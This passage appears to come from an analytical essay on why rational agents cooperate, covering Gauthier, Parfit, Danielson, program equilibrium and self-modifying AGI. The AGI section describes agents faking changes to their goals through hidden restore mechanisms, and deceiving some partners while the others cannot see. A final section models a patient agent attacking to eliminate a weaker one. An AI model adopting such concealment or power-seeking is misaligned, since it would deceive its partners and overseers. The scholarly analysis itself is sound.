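According to Gauthier, an agreement is fair if it makes the largest concession as small as possible. A player's concession is the share of its greatest possible gain that it gives up. The wire agent gets 1 tonne without an agreement and could get at most 3⅔ while still leaving its neighbour with 1 orchard, so its greatest possible gain is 2⅔ tonnes. Mutual handover gives it 2 of those, so it concedes a quarter, as does its neighbour. Because concessions are proportions, counting in half-tonnes would not change them.

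The fifth premise depends on how well agents can recognise each other. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When one meets a straightforward maximiser, it mistakes the other for its own kind and is exploited with probability q. In all other meetings both players defect. The average payoffs are:

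- constrained maximiser: P + rp(R − P) − (1 − r)q(P − S)
- straightforward maximiser: P + rq(T − P)

The constrained maximiser does better if

p/q > (T − P)/(R − P) + [(1 − r)/r] · (P − S)/(R − P).

Gauthier uses T=1, R=2/3, P=1/3 and S=0, which reduces the right-hand side to 1 + 1/r. If half the population are constrained maximisers, successful recognition has to be more than three times as likely as exploitation. Other payoffs and populations give different limits for p/q:

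| Share of constrained maximisers | Gauthier's payoffs | Usual payoffs | Usual payoffs with T=9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| 50% | 3 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 2.1 | 4.1 |

As the share approaches 100%, the limit approaches (T − P)/(R − P), which equals 1/(1 − patience threshold). This value is 2 when the threshold is 1/2 and 4 when it is 3/4. So if a strong temptation to exploit makes it hard for agents to cooperate in repeated play, they will also need better recognition in single plays.

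Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves the calculation by allowing for accidental exploitation, but argues that it may apply only to a single agent entering a population of simple rule-followers. The formula takes r as given, but if everyone is choosing a disposition, r depends on what the others choose. With Gauthier's payoffs and a p/q of 5, becoming a constrained maximiser is advantageous only if more than a quarter of the population are constrained maximisers. A population made up entirely of either straightforward or constrained maximisers would therefore stay as it is. This makes the choice of disposition a kind of stag hunt, in which rational agents could get stuck at the worse equilibrium.

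Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, objects that Gauthier doesn't explain how agents come to internalise the disposition. Chiotis suggests that repeated dealings create social conventions, which support cooperative behaviour and make it easier to know what other people are like. These conventions could raise both r and p/q, but cooperation would then depend on repetition again.

### Can a rational disposition lead to irrational acts?

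The last premise is the most disputed. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, accepts that being trustworthy may be in an agent's interest but denies that this makes every trustworthy act rational. The philosopher Holly Smith has made a similar objection.

Parfit imagines two people on a desert island who can't hide their intentions. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The second becomes someone who ignores threats, because that is the only way to stay free. Then, in a careless moment, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Ignoring this threat means death, but the disposition that leads the second person to ignore it was rational to acquire.

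Gauthier once accepted that ignoring the threat would be rational. He later added the condition that the agent must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition to ignore threats made its life go better. Parfit replies that the disposition may have saved the agent's life in the past. If so, the revised view still implies that it is rational to die rather than give up a coconut, even if a rescue party has just landed.

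Gauthier could instead require that the disposition be in the agent's interest at the time of acting. This deals with the coconut example, but it also undermines the case for keeping promises. Trustworthiness is useful to an agent while it is negotiating an agreement. But when the time comes to keep the agreement, an agent that could break it quickly and in secret would do better to lose the disposition just long enough to cheat.

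Parfit holds that the ordinary theory of self-interest already tells agents to acquire useful dispositions. In an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but it doesn't follow that the mad things he does afterwards are rational.

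A defender of Gauthier might answer that agents can't easily acquire a disposition if they think the acts it leads to are irrational. Parfit grants that acquiring the disposition could be harder, and that believing Gauthier's theory might then be useful, but a belief can be useful without being true.

This dispute matters less than it might seem for predicting whether agents will cooperate, because both sides agree that an agent would often gain by becoming visibly trustworthy. They disagree about what to call its later acts. Whether an agent can bind itself like this is a separate, practical question.

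### Exploiting those who always cooperate

Peter Danielson's *Artificial Morality* (1992) argues that a constrained maximiser is not the most successful kind of agent when dispositions are visible. Danielson describes a "reciprocal cooperator", who cooperates only when this is needed to get the other player's cooperation. Like a constrained maximiser, it cooperates with constrained maximisers and with its own kind, but it defects against someone who always cooperates and gets 5 instead of 3. On Gauthier's own standard, this seems to be the more rational disposition.

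One reply is that the reciprocal cooperator may lose its advantage over the constrained maximiser. If agents who always cooperate do badly and gradually disappear, it has nobody left to exploit.

Another reply is that the reciprocal cooperator has to distinguish unconditional cooperators from constrained maximisers, since both may seem willing to cooperate. If it tries to exploit such a player, it gains T − R = 2 when the player always cooperates, but loses R − P = 2 when the player is a constrained maximiser who sees the defection coming. The attempt is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the player is an unconditional cooperator is above 1/2. With T = 9, that threshold falls to 1/4. These replies show that the gains from exploitation are limited, but not that exploitation is irrational where victims are plentiful and easy to identify.

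### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can be fully transparent to each other. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz considered games in which each player submits a program that receives the text of the other player's program before choosing a move. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even in a prisoner's dilemma that is played only once.

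Two programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves will both defect if one contains an extra space. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot that avoids this problem. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects.

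Two FairBots cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can prove X. Here, X is the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If X were provable, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, which would make X true. The system can prove this implication, so it can also prove X, and both FairBots find that proof and cooperate.

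FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone. A variant called PrudentBot additionally searches for a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but it defects against the unconditional cooperator, much as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator does.

*Robust Program Equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) replaces proofs with simulation. Two programs that simulate each other would normally never finish, so Oesterheld's program has a small probability ε of cooperating without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two copies play each other with ε = 0.05, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier one copies that move, so both players cooperate.

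A program that always defects gets 5 with probability 0.05 and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2, compared with 3 for cooperating. With the usual payoffs, full cooperation is a best reply if ε is at most one-third. Generous tit for tat has the same limit on forgiveness, because the simulation takes the place of the previous round.

This kind of cooperation requires that each player can read the other's program, that the program shown is the one that will act, and that nobody can replace it afterwards. The programs also need enough computing power to search for proofs or run simulations. If these conditions hold, agents with quite different goals can cooperate even if they are impatient or play only once. They still have to settle on terms, since these programs can enforce lopsided agreements as easily as equal ones.

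### Changing one's own goals

Agents that can't show each other their programs may still be able to show what they want. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) might change its own final goals to become a better partner.

An agent can sometimes gain by changing its own goals, though this seems to conflict with the idea that keeping one's goals is a convergent sub-goal. Behaving as if its goals had changed may not be enough, because other agents may respond to the goals themselves. Suppose the orchard agent can hand over its mine first, and the wire agent promises to hand over the hillside afterwards. Once the wire agent has the mine, keeping the hillside gives it 4 tonnes instead of 3. The orchard agent foresees this, so it keeps the mine, and each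 gets 1. If the wire agent visibly adds to its goals a penalty worth more than one tonne for breaking a promise, the orchard agent can trust it. The wire agent then gets 3 tonnes, so it is better off by the goals it had before the change.

Changing the agent's goals avoids Parfit's objection. The wire agent keeps its promise because its new goals make that the best choice, so there is no need to claim that acting against one's own goals is rational.

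Miller and colleagues give three conditions for an agent to change its own goals. The agent must expect the change to serve its present goals, it must care how others will treat it, and others must be able to observe its goals at least partly. An agent far more powerful than all the others has little reason to change its goals.

Adopting a partner's goals is itself a prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as the original game, unless each agent makes its change depend on the other's. Suppose the wire agent comes to value each orchard as much as half a tonne of wire. Handing over its hillside is then its best move whatever its neighbour does, as it is at any value above a third of a tonne. If only the wire agent changes, the neighbour keeps its mine and gets 4 orchards, and the wire agent gets no wire. If both change, the wire agent gets 3 tonnes of wire and the neighbour gets 3 orchards.

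An agent that has already changed its goals may be persuaded to change them again. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, a machine that wants paperclips and a machine that wants thumbtacks agree to value both equally. They then meet a powerful third machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Both agree, because under their current goals the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The first machine, which originally wanted to make paperclips, now wants to destroy them. It could have protected itself by also ruling out any later change that was bad for paperclips. But if that clause had made it easier for the machine to stop valuing thumbtacks, its partner would have trusted it less.

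An agent can gain even more by only pretending to change its goals, if nobody notices. It might hide a mechanism that later restores its old goals, so partners will look for evidence that is hard to fake. The ability to change goals can also make reputation less effective at deterring cheating. An agent that has cheated someone can repair its standing by altering itself again, so it has less to lose.

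An agent can also gain in a conflict by changing its goals. If two players have to agree on how to split $100, one who has come to hate getting less than $80 will probably get $80. If both have made this change, both get nothing. Being unable to lie can hurt an agent. Suppose an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the agent can lie, the attackers never know which it is, and they only raid the fields. If it can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever this is true, so the attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak, and they destroy it.

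Miller and colleagues think agents under severe competition might give up nearly all of their original goals. If slightly less successful agents die, and the others reward trustworthiness, each agent gains by caring a little more about being a good partner and a little less about its original goals. The agents would all do better if they agreed to limit how much of their goals they give up, but each would be tempted to break the agreement. Miller and colleagues present this as a possibility and support it with examples, but it would take a full model to show how likely it is.

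### Where the argument fails

The case for cooperation is weakest when one agent is much stronger than the other. The stronger agent loses less when cooperation collapses, so P, its payoff from mutual defection, is higher. With T=5 and R=3, raising P from 1 to 2 raises the patience threshold from 1/2 to 2/3, and at P=2.5 it is 4/5. If P reaches 3, no amount of patience makes cooperation worthwhile. If the stronger agent can push the weaker one's security level down from 1 to 0.2, the folk theorem allows agreements, much like tribute, that give the weaker agent barely more than 0.2.

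Hobbes could set this aside because he thought people roughly equal. He added that even unequal people will make peace only on equal terms, because they *think* themselves equal. That doesn't help an agent that knows it is weaker. Gauthier tries to exclude tribute by adding the condition that nobody may enter the bargaining with gains made by worsening another's position. This makes the agreement fairer, but a strong agent that could do better by ignoring the condition needs some other reason to accept it. Chiotis notes that such theories have to explain why people who take no interest in each other shouldn't exploit weaker people.

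A known final round removes the threat of retaliation, and a change in power can create such a round. Suppose both agents know that in ten rounds the wire agent will be strong enough to ignore its neighbour. Nothing either agent does in the tenth round can affect how the other treats it later, so both defect in that round and, reasoning backwards, in all the earlier ones. Cooperation is easier to sustain when the date is uncertain. If the wire agent has a 10% chance of becoming dominant in each round, and the orchard agent will then fare the same whatever it did before, the orchard agent's discount factor falls from, say, 0.95 to 0.855, which is still well above the threshold for cooperation. Programs and altered goals can sustain cooperation even in a known last round, if nobody can undo them when that round arrives.

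Undetected defection is a problem for every mechanism described here. Retaliation works only if defection has a reasonable chance of being exposed, and constrained maximisers must be able to recognise each other. Miller and colleagues point out that even when an agent's goals are visible, only some observers may be able to see them. An agent could promise to give paperclips at least half the weight in its goals, then go below half in a way that only one neighbour can see, and win that neighbour over at the others' expense.

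When an agent can eliminate the other player, patience can lead it to attack instead of cooperate. Suppose the wire agent can try to seize its neighbour's mine for good. An attempt uses up 5 tonnes and succeeds 90% of the time. Success brings 4 tonnes in every round from then on, and failure brings 0. Attacking is worth 3.6/(1 − δ) − 5 and cooperating is worth 3/(1 − δ), so attacking is better if δ is above 0.88. An agent with δ = 0.7 would cooperate, since it is patient enough not to cheat but not patient enough to give up 5 tonnes now for the later gains from an attack. One with δ = 0.95 would attack. The neighbour can't retaliate afterwards, so promises or threats about later rounds have no effect.

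This was the Foole's best case, a benefit large enough to put a man beyond the power of others. Hobbes answered that rebels can't reasonably expect to succeed, but that depends on the odds. If the wire agent's attack had a 70% chance of success instead of 90%, it would average 2.8 tonnes a round even before subtracting what it gave up to attack, so it would do better to cooperate no matter how patient it was. Hobbes also argued that anyone who takes a throne by force teaches others to do the same, which applies only if there are others left to learn from the example.
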